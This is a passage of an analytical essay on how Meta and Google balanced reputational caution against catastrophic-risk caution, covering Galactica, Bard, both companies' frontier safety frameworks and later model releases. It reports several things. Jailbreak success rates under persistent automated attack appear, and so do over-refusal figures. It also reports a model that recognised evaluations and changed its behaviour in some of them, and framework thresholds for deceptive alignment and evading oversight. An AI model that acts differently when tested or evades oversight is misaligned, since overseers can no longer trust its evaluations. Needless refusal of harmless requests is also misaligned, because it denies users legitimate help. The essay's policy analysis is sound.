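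The researchers also tested Galactica for ordinary harms. One benchmark pairs a more stereotyped sentence with a less stereotyped one and counts how often a model assigns the first a higher probability. A model that favored neither would score 50%. Galactica scored 60.5%, GPT-3 67.2% and Meta's earlier model OPT 69.5%. Galactica also produced less toxic text than the other models. Its truthfulness result was more worrying. On 817 multiple-choice questions designed to catch common misconceptions, the largest Galactica model picked the right answer 26% of the time. That beat the other models compared, but Taylor and colleagues acknowledged it was still low.

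Scientists were posting the model's mistakes within hours of its launch. In the blog post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism*, the statistician Andrew Gelman quoted an MIT Technology Review article that described some of them. Galactica made up papers and sometimes attributed them to real authors. It wrote an article on the history of bears in space as readily as one on the speed of light. In *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, Snoswell and Burgess (2022) asked it to explain concepts from their own fields. Its answers used the right vocabulary but got the details wrong, for example by mixing up two related algorithms. Other users got it to write serious-looking papers on the benefits of antisemitism and of eating crushed glass.

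The critics mainly feared that readers might believe the model because it sounded like a scientist, and that dishonest authors might use it to produce fraudulent papers in bulk. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried it on subjects he knew and found it "was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". Simon Greenhill, another academic, called it a great service to paper mills, businesses that sell fake research. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter that collected these remarks, quoted nobody who was worried about weapons.

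The researchers' own safety tests had the same gap. Their section on toxicity and bias covered stereotypes, toxic language and truthfulness, but not whether a model trained on chemical reactions and proteins could help someone make a poison or a pathogen. Galactica probably offered little such help. Its accuracy at assigning keywords to proteins less similar to those in its training data stopped improving as the model got larger. The researchers suspected that it was matching new sequences to similar ones it had already seen. Still, nobody had to show that Galactica was harmless in this respect before Meta published its weights.

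### Why Meta withdrew only the demo

Meta took the demo down after three days, but the model stayed available, and Meta invited researchers in its statement to keep using it. According to Meta's (2022) change log for the model's page, on 18 November staff at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, disabled the box where visitors could try the largest version. In July 2026 anyone could still download that version's files from the page *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, which recorded 701 downloads in the previous month.

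Withdrawing the demo therefore reduced casual exposure to Galactica much more than it reduced access to the model. Anyone with a web browser could use the demo. The largest version has 120 billion parameters, which alone take up about 240 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, so running it requires several specialised chips. The smaller versions run on an ordinary computer, but setting them up takes some technical knowledge. The withdrawal addressed the fear that readers would be misled, because a curious student would no longer come across Galactica by accident. It did little to address the fear of deliberate fraud, because a paper mill needed only one competent programmer to keep using the model.

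People at Meta gave different reasons for taking down the Galactica demo. LeCun wrote in the comments below Gelman's post that the team was so distraught at the reaction that it removed the demo without instruction from public relations, marketing or research management. Pineau told VentureBeat (2023) a year later that Meta had acted "to make sure that people were not misled into using it". Both accounts may be true. In LeCun's account, the researchers were protecting themselves from abuse, which is close to reputational caution but on the part of a handful of individuals rather than the company. In Pineau's, they were protecting the public from an ordinary harm. Both speakers were also defending their employer and had no reason to volunteer that the headlines were damaging it.

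Oddly, Meta kept BlenderBot available after it made racist remarks but withdrew Galactica after it produced bad science. Meta had presented BlenderBot as research and entertainment and warned that its statements might be untrue, whereas LeCun had promised that Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". Galactica's critics were also the scientists it was meant to serve.

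In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, AI researcher Andrew Ng suggested that widespread distrust of Meta had also sharpened the reaction, though he wanted the company to have assessed the benefits and harms more thoroughly before opening the demo. Stability AI had released Stable Diffusion with few safeguards and drawn little criticism. If Ng is right, the same faults carried a higher institutional risk for Meta than for a start-up. He thought the harsher reaction to Meta was partly fair, since a large company can put a flawed product in front of many more people.

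### LLaMA and Voicebox

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of general-purpose language models, and asked researchers to apply for the weights. Meta said it restricted access to prevent misuse. When someone asked LeCun about the application form, he replied that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, "people threw vitriol at our face" and said it would destroy the fabric of society. On his account, Meta restricted LLaMA because of the criticism of Galactica, not because of the new model's abilities.

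The restriction lasted about a week, until someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, as VentureBeat noted. Copies of the weights then spread too widely for Meta to recall. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asking about the leak and the risk of spam, fraud, malware and harassment.

Meta could have drawn either of two lessons from the leak. One was that making people apply for access cannot keep a model's weights from spreading, so a dangerous model would need real security. The other was that the leak had caused no obvious disaster, so containing the weights mattered less than people had feared. In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 for anyone to download and for most companies to use commercially, which was closer to the second lesson. Competition may explain the release just as well, because a good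 free model made it harder for OpenAI to charge for its own.

Meta still showed some restraint. In June 2023, between the leak and the release of Llama 2, it announced Voicebox, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a two-second recording. Meta published a paper and some samples but withheld the model and code, citing "the potential risks of misuse". It also described a classifier that could tell Voicebox's output from real speech.

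Voice cloning can be used for fraud and impersonation, which are ordinary harms. The start-up ElevenLabs had launched a voice-cloning service in January, and users had quickly made it imitate celebrities saying vile things. Meta could therefore prevent only part of the harm by withholding its model, as Google could with Imagen after Stable Diffusion. Withholding it still kept a powerful tool from people who did not want to pay or register an account with a company, and it kept Meta's name out of the resulting scandals. The public record does not show which mattered more to Meta. In either case, Meta was still willing to withhold a model seven months after ChatGPT, when it was giving its text models away.

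### The Frontier AI Framework

None of these decisions was based on a measured danger of mass casualties. Meta first published rules for that kind of danger in February 2025, in its Frontier AI Framework. At an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and 15 other companies had promised to publish such rules.

The framework covered two areas, cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Its method works backwards from catastrophe. Staff start with a set of catastrophic outcomes, imagine how an attacker with high or low skill might bring each about, and identify the capabilities an AI model would need to make the plan work. They then assign the model to one of three levels:

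| Risk level | What the model would do for an attacker | What Meta would do |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Uniquely enable the attacker to carry out a threat scenario | Stop development and restrict access to a few experts |
| High | Give significant help without being enough to carry it out | Keep the model inside a core research team until safeguards lower the risk |
| Moderate | Give no significant help | Release it with suitable safeguards |

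IoT World Today's *Meta Plans to Limit Release of Risky AI Systems* gave two examples of threat scenarios: the spread of biological weapons as powerful as known agents, and widespread economic damage through long-running, large-scale scams.

The rule at the top level appears strict, since a company that stops development gives up the product. But much depends on the word "uniquely", which also appears in Meta's revised version 1.1. If a rival has already released a model that would enable the same attack, Meta's model does not uniquely enable it, and the case for stopping weakens. There is a sensible argument for this, since the attacker could get the same help elsewhere, but every developer can reason the same way, so the least careful one effectively sets the limit for all. The framework also promised security against theft only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable.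 Meta itself decides which level a model has reached.

The framework is ambiguous evidence of Meta's motive. Meta had promised it to the governments that hosted the Seoul summit, and failing to publish would have been embarrassing. But the document concerns severe harm and ties release to a model's capabilities rather than to likely press coverage. Version 1.1 also states that it does not cover the full range of risks that Meta assesses. Offensive output, privacy and the protection of children fell under other rules.

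### Risk reviews and chatbots for children

Meta was loosening those other rules while it adopted the framework. In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the risk reviews for changes to Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Until then, people had reviewed whether a change might invade privacy, harm minors or help falsehoods spread. Under the new process, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision from an AI system. Meta responded that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new and complicated issues. According to NPR, the documents showed that Meta was also considering automating reviews in sensitive areas, including risks to young people and "AI safety".

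Meta apparently cut the reviews to move faster, and they concerned ordinary harms. Some grew out of privacy checks that the Federal Trade Commission had required, so Meta was cutting more than protection for its image. It is unclear whether the cuts also affected anything relevant to catastrophic risk, because NPR's account did not define "AI safety" and the frontier framework had its own process.

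In August 2025, a Reuters investigation by Jeff Horwitz reported more disturbing findings. He had obtained more than 200 pages of Meta's internal standards for its chatbots. They permitted a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", although they ruled out describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed a bot to argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about the passages on romantic talk with children, Meta removed them and said that they had been erroneous and inconsistent with its policies.

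This counts as an ordinary harm only because of its scale. Meta appears to have permitted it to increase engagement. Two people told Reuters that Zuckerberg had scolded managers in 2024 for moving too cautiously on digital companions and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. LeCun had said nearly the same about BlenderBot, which avoided the subject of religion, but Zuckerberg was complaining about companions that teenagers could use.

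Meta seems to have removed the rule to protect its reputation, since it acted only when a reporter called. Fear of a scandal protected children when the approval process had not, but it came late. Reviewers who feared a scandal would have cut the passage when they first read the document.

### The move away from open weights

Zuckerberg had been the best-known advocate of open models among the heads of large technology companies. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Speaking to investors at about the same time, he wondered whether sharing very large models mainly helped competitors.

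Meta launched its next flagship model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 without releasing the weights. Withholding them let Meta keep its safeguards in place, and a company that wants to charge for a model also has a commercial reason not to give it away. No public evidence shows how much each reason mattered, but the timing gives some support to the commercial one. Meta had spent heavily on rebuilding its AI division, and Fortune (2026) reported its claim that Muse Spark matched the previous model's capabilities with less than a tenth of the computing power, which gave Meta reason to hide its methods from rivals.

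On the same day, in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta replaced its framework with a second version, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. The new version added loss of human control to the two existing risk areas and applied to both open and closed models. In the announcement, Meta addressed offensive or illegal content separately, under its "long-standing safety policies". It also described policies "to ensure ideological balance" and claimed that Muse Spark was among the best models at avoiding political bias. Political goodwill is part of what reputational caution protects, so this kind of caution persisted at Meta, though its focus had partly shifted from output that might offend to output that might look partisan.

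### What the Muse Spark tests found

Meta published the detailed evidence in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* on 28 April, 20 days after the launch. Before Meta added safeguards, its staff could not rule out that the model would materially help someone carry out one of the threat scenarios involving chemical or biological weapons, and they rated it "high risk" in that area. They rated the risks of cyberattack and loss of control "moderate or lower". Meta then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added monitoring for persistent misuse, judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower", and released it.

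The company's tests compared Muse Spark with three rivals:

| Test | Muse Spark | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused dangerous biology requests | 98.0% | 75.4% | 95.4% | 59.2% |
| Refused requests about chemical agents | 99.4% | 88.4% | 97.6% | 96.6% |
| Broke content rules under persistent attack | 44.6% | 37.6% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| Refused harmless requests | 8.0% | 8.3% | 2.0% | 2.1% |

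The first two rows are the strongest sign of catastrophic-risk caution at Meta in any of these cases, but the third complicates that evidence. An automated attacker that adapted its approach over several turns got Muse Spark to break Meta's content rules in 44.6% of attempts. This suggests that refusing a plain request is much easier than resisting a determined person. But the rules cover many subjects besides weapons, so the figure does not show that nearly half of such attacks would produce instructions for making nerve gas. The last row shows that Muse Spark refused harmless requests about four times as often as two of its rivals. Meta accepted this even though its leaders had spent years complaining about boring chatbots.

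Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model the group had examined before. Meta's follow-up found that this recognition affected behaviour in three of 20 evaluations, and none of the three concerned dangerous capabilities. That is somewhat reassuring, but when a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use.

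Meta also had a legal motive, because California's SB 53 had been in force since January. But the law cannot fully explain the result, because a "moderate" rating would have been easier for a company interested only in compliance, and Meta reported an awkward one. It did so again on 9 July, when Meta (2026) rated Muse Spark 1.1 "high risk" before safeguards and released it after adding them. By then the framework had shaped the safeguards on two releases but had not stopped either.

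Meta also returned to open weights. The Hindustan Times reported in August 2026 that it had released Muse Glimmer, a model anyone could download, while Zuckerberg called for lower barriers to open models in the United States. Meta had not decided that open release was too dangerous in general when it chose to keep Muse Spark closed.

In September Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. If so, this is the first case here in which Meta held back a product to its own disadvantage and gave a reason that may include severe risk. "Security" could refer to cyberattacks that the model might assist, theft of its weights or flaws that would expose users' data. Zuckerberg also had a reason to make this claim. Other executives were calling for the whole industry to slow down, and he could cite Meta's delay to support his suggestion that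 this was unnecessary.

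## Google's release reviews after ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, Google had reviewers who considered almost every kind of harm. If Google weakened their review to release products faster despite bias or inaccuracy, it would also have weakened whatever check the reviewers provided against severe harm. Google is therefore the most direct test of whether relaxing reputational caution also relaxes catastrophic-risk caution when both rely on the same review steps.

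Google's undated outline, *The AI Principles Review Process*, describes the main review. Any team could request one, and reviewers also looked at forthcoming research papers and product ideas. They weighed the scale and scope of the possible benefits and harms, applied precedents from earlier cases, consulted colleagues who specialised in privacy, security or fairness, and decided whether the project should go ahead. The outline does not limit the review to ordinary harm, so the same people would have reviewed a biased photo filter and a model that could help with a cyberattack.

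Some products may also have had no ethics review. Two employees told Bloomberg in 2023 that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary (*Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say*, 2023, Insurance Journal's reprint of Bloomberg's investigation). Separate reviews were compulsory for research papers, for Google Cloud's products and customer deals, and for research in sensitive areas such as biometrics and children. Google's review of sensitive research considered the company's own interests as well as the public's. The Reuters report by Dave and Dastin on the "sensitive topics" review quotes an internal page warning that harmless-looking projects could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

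### The "code red"

In December 2022 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, declared a "code red" over ChatGPT. The New York Times reported the following month, from a slide presentation it had seen, that Google planned to unveil more than 20 products in 2023 and demonstrate a search engine with chatbot features. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who had left daily work at the company in 2019, returned for meetings and approved some of the plans. The Advanced Technology Review Council, a panel that included the research chief Jeff Dean and the chief legal officer Kent Walker, met less than two weeks after ChatGPT's debut to review the company's AI projects.

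The New York Times also reported how Google planned to approve so many products quickly. Under a fast-track process called the "Green Lane", Google would push the employees who checked that technology was fair and ethical to approve it sooner. The company would also look for ways to let AI teams conduct their own reviews, and would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted when releasing the technology. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that "recalibrate" obviously meant "increase", and promised that OpenAI would accept less risk as its models grew more powerful.

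There was a reasonable case for some of this. Some employees thought that public feedback would improve the technology faster than internal testing could. If a chatbot gives a biased answer, the company can apologise and correct it, and may learn about faults its staff would never have found. The same approach works badly for catastrophic risk, where the first serious failure may be irreversible. Letting a team review its own product is also riskier when the possible harm is severe. Users can complain about a bad answer after the launch, but a team that overlooks a dangerous capability may not find out until someone has used it.

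ChatGPT's reception showed that the public would forgive a chatbot for making things up, but it provided almost no evidence about the danger of a future model that could help someone make a weapon. If Google responded by raising its tolerance for "risk" in general, it could have become less cautious about catastrophic harm on the basis of a lesson about embarrassment.

### Copyright, privacy and antitrust

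In the presentation, Google listed copyright, privacy and antitrust as the technology's primary risks, none of which is catastrophic. Antitrust is the clearest example of institutional risk, since regulators were already investigating Google for anti-competitive practices. A monopoly can hurt the public too, but antitrust would be an odd primary risk to list for chatbots unless Google was mainly worried about what regulators would do to the company. Copyright and privacy violations harm artists and people whose details appear in training data, and they also expose Google to lawsuits.

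The slides set different standards for different products. For the search chatbot, the priorities were getting facts right, ensuring safety and eliminating misinformation. For other products, Google would try to "curb" problems with hate and toxicity, danger and misinformation, without aiming to prevent them altogether. For example, it would block certain words to reduce hate speech.

Google thus kept the stricter standard for the product its main business depended on. This fits reputational caution, because an error in search would have damaged the brand more than an error in a wallpaper maker. It also makes sense as protection for the public, since people rely on search engines for facts and rarely use a wallpaper maker for anything important.

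"Danger", which the article does not define, is the only category on that list that could include severe harm. Most of the products the article names had little potential for catastrophe: an image editor, a tool for visualising shoes, a feature for trying on clothes and a video summariser. But Google was also planning tools to help programmers write and complete code, which could in principle help someone write malicious software. If "danger" covered that possibility, Google lowered its standard for cyberattacks along with its standard for toxicity. "Danger" more likely meant hazardous advice, which was what the safety rules for Google's earlier chatbot LaMDA mostly covered.

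Google's leaders published a longer list of risks that same month. *Why we focus on AI (and to what end)*, signed by Pichai, Dean and three colleagues, listed misuse, unsafe use and worse cybersecurity as well as bias and misinformation, according to The Decoder's *Google's top management takes position on AI progress*. Another signatory, Demis Hassabis, ran DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google had bought in 2014. He told *Time* that AI was close to producing tools that could deeply damage civilisation, and urged competitors to be more careful. So people at the top of the company were worried about catastrophe when Google drew up its plans to speed up approvals, but the published accounts do not show that this worry affected the plans.

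### Bard

Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. In a promotional video, Bard made a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope, and shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell sharply. This happened before the public could use Bard, and it was the kind of episode that reputational caution had been meant to prevent.

Employees asked about Bard at a company-wide meeting on 2 March, according to *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees* (Mollman, 2023), which draws on CNBC's reporting. One employee pointed out that language models are good at sounding human and bad at getting facts right, and asked why search should be their first big use. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, replied that Bard was "not search" but a creative companion, although Google could not stop people from using it for search. Another employee called the launch a knee-jerk reaction.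 Pichai disagreed and said that Google had worked on AI for a long time.

Krawczyk's answer changed what counted as a failure, because a false statement is a serious defect in a search engine but a smaller one in a brainstorming tool. His answer did not help users who would treat Bard as a search engine anyway, which he admitted would happen.

Bloomberg based its account of events inside Google on internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former workers. One employee who tested Bard called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third wrote that its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February an employee posted a message in an internal group calling Bard "worse than useless" and asking the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed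 that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts wrong.

In March, members of the responsible innovation group, which was charged with upholding Google's AI Principles, formally objected to Bard's release. Their risk evaluation concluded that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Jen Gennai, who led AI governance, overruled the reviewers. Gennai said the decision was not hers alone. She said that she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, and that they approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards, further training and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to the public shortly afterwards.

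The two versions differ over who made the decision, but in both, specialists in harm advised against the launch and executives went ahead. Executives often have to weigh such advice against other considerations, and some employees thought Google had done enough checks and that Bard was safer than its rivals. Still, the group Gennai described included leaders responsible for the products Google was in a hurry to launch, and she did not say that anyone from the responsible innovation group had a vote.

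The objections that Bloomberg reported all concern ordinary harm. Bad diving advice could kill people one at a time, and flying advice that led to a crash would endanger only the people who followed it and those nearby. No tester in the account raised weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The full risk evaluation is not public and may have covered more than Bloomberg's sources described. But if executives had overruled a warning about mass casualties, one of the 18 unhappy sources would probably have mentioned it.

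Google scored each product's readiness in several categories. At a meeting in December, Gennai told the responsible innovation group that engineers still had to reach 100% on child safety, but that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough on fairness, Google's term for reducing bias. Bloomberg did not explain how Google calculated the scores, so an 85% can't be taken to mean that 15% of answers were biased. Her advice suggests that Google could relax one standard while keeping another, at least where each had its own score, but Bloomberg mentioned no score for severe harm.

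Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders had also decided the public might forgive a product's shortcomings if the company called it an "experiment". That label reduces the risk to the company by lowering expectations, and it may protect a few users who take the warning seriously, but it does not make a capable model less useful to a criminal.

Meanwhile, the people at Google who studied harm lost standing. Workers said the company had told staff responsible for safety and ethics not to get in the way of new products or try to kill them. At least three members of the responsible AI team, including its head of governance and programmes, left in the January layoffs of about 12,000 people across the company. Google replied that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in those teams.

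Most of the witnesses blamed competition, which supports the common-cause hypothesis. But Insurance Journal's reprint also contains a sign that ethical concerns were losing credibility. Product and engineering employees tended to cite Google's public commitment to ethics when explaining why it had been slow to market. That loss of credibility could spread, because engineers who blame "ethics" for a commercial failure may not ask which kind of ethical concern caused the delay.

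Among Google's leaders, talk of catastrophe doesn't seem to have lost credibility in the same way. Bloomberg observed that when Google's management discussed ethics in public, it tended to talk about hypothetical, all-powerful AI that people could not control. Some critics saw this as marketing. Staff who worked on everyday harm had reason to resent it, since executives were discussing a distant danger while discounting a present one.

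### The Frontier Safety Framework

Google's published process for severe risks came from the DeepMind side of the company. In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group to form Google DeepMind. The merged group published its first Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, about 17 months after the code red and in the same month as the Seoul summit, where companies promised such frameworks. Google DeepMind lists three revisions since then, in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026.

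The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) deals only with severe risks and a lower tier called "significant", and leaves everything else to the company's other practices. It covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation, and models that speed up AI research or escape human control. For each, staff identify the main routes to severe harm and define a capability threshold, which Google calls a "critical capability level". This is the minimum that a model would have to be able to do to make one of those routes possible.

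Google then tests a new frontier model before its first release outside the company. Testers may give the model extra tools and computing power, since an attacker could do the same. Google sets an "alert threshold" below the critical level to leave time for a closer assessment and a response plan. If a model reaches the critical level for misuse, Google must protect its trained parameters against theft and reduce the remaining risk from release to an acceptable level. It must also write a safety case, an argument that the safeguards are sufficient.

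The revisions mostly extended this process. Version 2.0 dealt with deceptive alignment, in which a model deliberately works against human control while appearing to cooperate, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*. For version 3.0, Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened the definitions of the critical levels. Version 3.1 added the lower tier and strengthened security against insiders and well-funded criminals. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of the research organisation GovAI judged the latest version a meaningful improvement.

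Google's framework still lets the company consider the capabilities and safeguards of rivals' public models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If those models are equally capable and have weak safeguards, the framework treats the additional risk from Google's own release as probably low. This lets a careless competitor lower the standard for everyone, as does the word "uniquely" in Meta's framework.

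Google also allows itself to skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if the "appropriate governance function" accepts the risk. The framework does not require safeguards against misuse when Google uses a model only internally.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro's late model card

In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, without a model card (Google's equivalent of a system card). Google still had not published the card on 9 April, when Fortune (2025) reported that its absence appeared to break promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. Google had also declined to say whether it had given the model to American or British government evaluators. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Fortune that nobody would accept a car or plane whose maker rushed it to market and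 looked into its safety later.

Google responded that the release was experimental. Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that the company had already tested the model for safety and would publish a model card when it made the model generally available. Google published a card later in April.

If Doshi was right, Google had run the tests but skipped the disclosure, which is a smaller failing than the one in Wachter's comparison. Outsiders couldn't check, though, because Google hadn't published the document that would have described the tests. Two years after Bard, Google was again using the word "experimental" to excuse a release that fell short of its usual standard. With Bard, Google had used the word to warn users to expect mistakes. That warning was irrelevant to the risk that someone might misuse Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the label didn't change what the model could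 do.

The delay suggests that a separate framework did not fully protect catastrophic-risk caution from the pressure to launch. It is poor evidence for spillover, because no one involved has publicly linked the missing card to Google's earlier prudishness, and competition is a simpler explanation.

Google's later reports gave more detail. For Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, Google described how its staff studied past high-impact cyberattacks with experts, estimated the cost of each step and asked how far AI could reduce that cost. In the card for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google disclosed that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*.

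### Gemini 4 Argon

On 30 September 2026 Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, its new flagship, but withheld it from the public. At first, the only outside users were cybersecurity specialists Google had vetted through its Fairwind Program. AFP reported that Google restricted access to avoid misuse by hackers (*Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, Arab News). Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach".

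Google published the evidence behind the decision in October, in its 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). According to the report's summary, which thezvi quotes in the newsletter analysis *Gemini 4 Argon*, Google could not rule out that the model, before safeguards, was approaching the critical levels for high-impact cyberattacks and for biological information that could contribute to severe harm. Google also could not rule out that Argon was nearing the lower-tier threshold for stealth, which concerns a model's potential to evade human oversight. The report also has sections on outside testing, attempts to get around the safeguards, and loss of control.

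The form of the restriction fits this explanation. Google gave trusted defenders and its own teams a version without cyber guardrails, Kavukcuoglu wrote in a passage quoted in Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. A company worried about attackers would want defenders to find and repair software flaws before anyone else got the model, whereas one mainly worried about embarrassing output would have little reason to choose its users by profession or remove safeguards for some of them. Google's handling of its chatbot Meena in 2020 had instead suggested a fear that screenshots of embarrassing output would circulate.

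Google was also behind OpenAI and Anthropic, which had launched stronger models since its last flagship release. Free Press Journal's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* noted that this release was in November 2025 and that investors were concerned about a delayed model. If competition alone determined how careful Google was, it probably would not have held back its best product at that time.

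However, the delay was short, and Google gave up only two weeks of sales. On 13 October it opened Argon to paying developers and businesses and to AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*. Users of Google's free service still had no access, but that restriction may have more to do with the cost of running the model than with danger.

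Google also had political reasons for caution. In June the US government had briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, and it had since created a voluntary process for examining powerful models before release, in which Google was taking part. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* suggested that Google wanted to avoid a standoff like Anthropic's. The restriction addressed a severe harm, but fear of the government could have contributed to it as much as fear of hackers, and the public record doesn't show how much each mattered.

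In its review of the safety report, thezvi found the major laboratories' practical decisions reasonable so far but complained that none of them would commit to anything. It also criticised Google for switching between older models in its comparisons so that Argon always looked better. The switching looks like ordinary brand protection, and it appears in the same report as the admissions about weapons and hacking.

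### What Google cut and what it added

| Review step | Harms it could cover | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| AI Principles review | Any | Google planned faster approvals and more self-review |
| Responsible innovation group's evaluation of Bard | Any, though the known objections concerned ordinary harm | Executives launched against its advice |
| Fairness score | Bias | Gennai suggested that 80 to 85% might be enough for launch |
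| Child safety score | Harm to children | Google kept the 100% requirement |
| Frontier Safety Framework | Severe harm, and later "significant" harm | Google introduced it in 2024 and extended it |

Google weakened the general steps in the first two rows, which were the ones that could have served both cautions. To that extent, the mechanism behind spillover was present. But no known evidence shows that either step had ever stopped or delayed a model because of catastrophic risk. LaMDA's safety rules did not specifically address mass-casualty weapons, and none of Bard's known critics mentioned such weapons. Google probably lost an opportunity to notice severe risks in later models more than it lost a working defence against them. The loss would have mattered most between early 2023 and May 2024, after Google had weakened the general reviews but before it published a framework for severe risk.

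Google built a new, narrower framework around measured capabilities rather than restoring the responsible innovation group's powers or returning to a general judgement about whether a technology did more good than harm. It apparently did so within the laboratory whose leader had been warning about catastrophe all along. According to the GovAI reviewer, versions of the framework before 3.1 referred to "Google DeepMind" where the current one refers to "Google". Google's record since 2024 therefore fits separation between the two kinds of caution better than spillover, although the delay in publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro model card shows that competition can affect both.

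*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* retains one weakness from the Bard review. Its governance section assigns responsibilities across the organisation and provides for escalation when necessary, but it does not specify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. In March 2023, the reviewers disagreed with the launch of Bard and Gennai escalated their analysis, but the leaders who received it went ahead.

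## The backlash against refusals and against the word "safety"

Spillover could also happen through lost credibility, even without a shared review step like the ones Google weakened. Several people who worried about catastrophe predicted this in 2022, and how users and governments later behaved partly tests their prediction.

### The warnings of 2022

One critic with some background in public relations called the content filters on public AI models "safety theater". The critic compared them to "hygiene theater" during the COVID-19 pandemic, which the critic thought had made people trust public health institutions less.

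The critic first questioned companies' motives. If a company filters its own model but publishes enough detail for others to copy it, the filter delays misuse by a few months at most, and somebody else gets the blame when the misuse comes. The critic reasoned that a company would not release the model at all if it really thought the capability was dangerous. The critic also feared that filters would hide problems from developers. Hiding harmful answers from users does not make a model safer if it can still produce them, and serious faults may survive if nobody looks at the outputs that would reveal them.

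The inference about motive is too quick, because a filter can still prevent harm from ordinary use, as keeping Imagen private did.

The critic also argued that the harm would spill over. The more that companies presented filters as safety, the more people would dismiss everyone who used the word, including those trying to prevent human extinction. This would matter most in the open-source movement, where people might otherwise have helped. The critic especially blamed OpenAI for marketing both the staged release of its language model GPT-2 and a ban on using DALL-E to make or edit photorealistic faces as safety measures. The critic wanted companies to admit when a filter protected them from lawsuits, and to use separate names for reducing bias and preventing extinction. The critic's evidence of the damage was a few tweets found by searching for "AI safety" and "AI ethics", which show that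 some people were annoyed but not how many.

In December 2022, Paul Christiano made a narrower argument about alignment, by which he means the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designer wants. He put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe from AI at around 10 to 20%, and considered alignment the main way to reduce it. But companies were already using alignment techniques to make chatbots extremely conservative. He feared that if companies held up those chatbots as successes, frustrated users would come to think that alignment meant "making AI systems inoffensive". Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, quoted this passage in a reply.

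That confusion has a technical basis. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings, can teach it to refuse both requests for slurs and requests for help with a pathogen. Someone who resents the first kind of refusal could easily come to resent the method.

Christiano thought complaints about censorship were overstated and that different developers could reasonably make different choices about sexual content or politics. He was not asking companies to drop their content rules. One reader objected that there would be no backlash if customers could pick a chatbot they liked. Christiano answered that people get politically worked up about things that don't affect their lives, though he agreed the reaction would be stronger if every AI behaved the same way.

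### Replies to the warnings

Commenters on the "safety theater" argument doubted that filters had much effect on opinions about catastrophic risk. They argued that the quarrel between people who study present harms and people who study extinction risk was older than the filters and had other causes. Timnit Gebru, who often criticised the second group, had far more followers than tweets complaining about filters would ever reach. One commenter also defended the filters, recalling that Twitter users had got a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-3 to make violent threats.

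Casper accepted Christiano's prediction but thought it left out a larger danger. He argued that people worried about extinction should work more on present problems such as biased systems, recommendation algorithms and self-driving cars. These problems matter in themselves, and solving them would produce tools and institutions that could be useful later. For example, a self-driving car has to detect unfamiliar situations, and a much more powerful system would have to as well. Laws against discriminatory AI would create definitions of harm, legal remedies and a bureaucracy, which could then slow the release of riskier systems.

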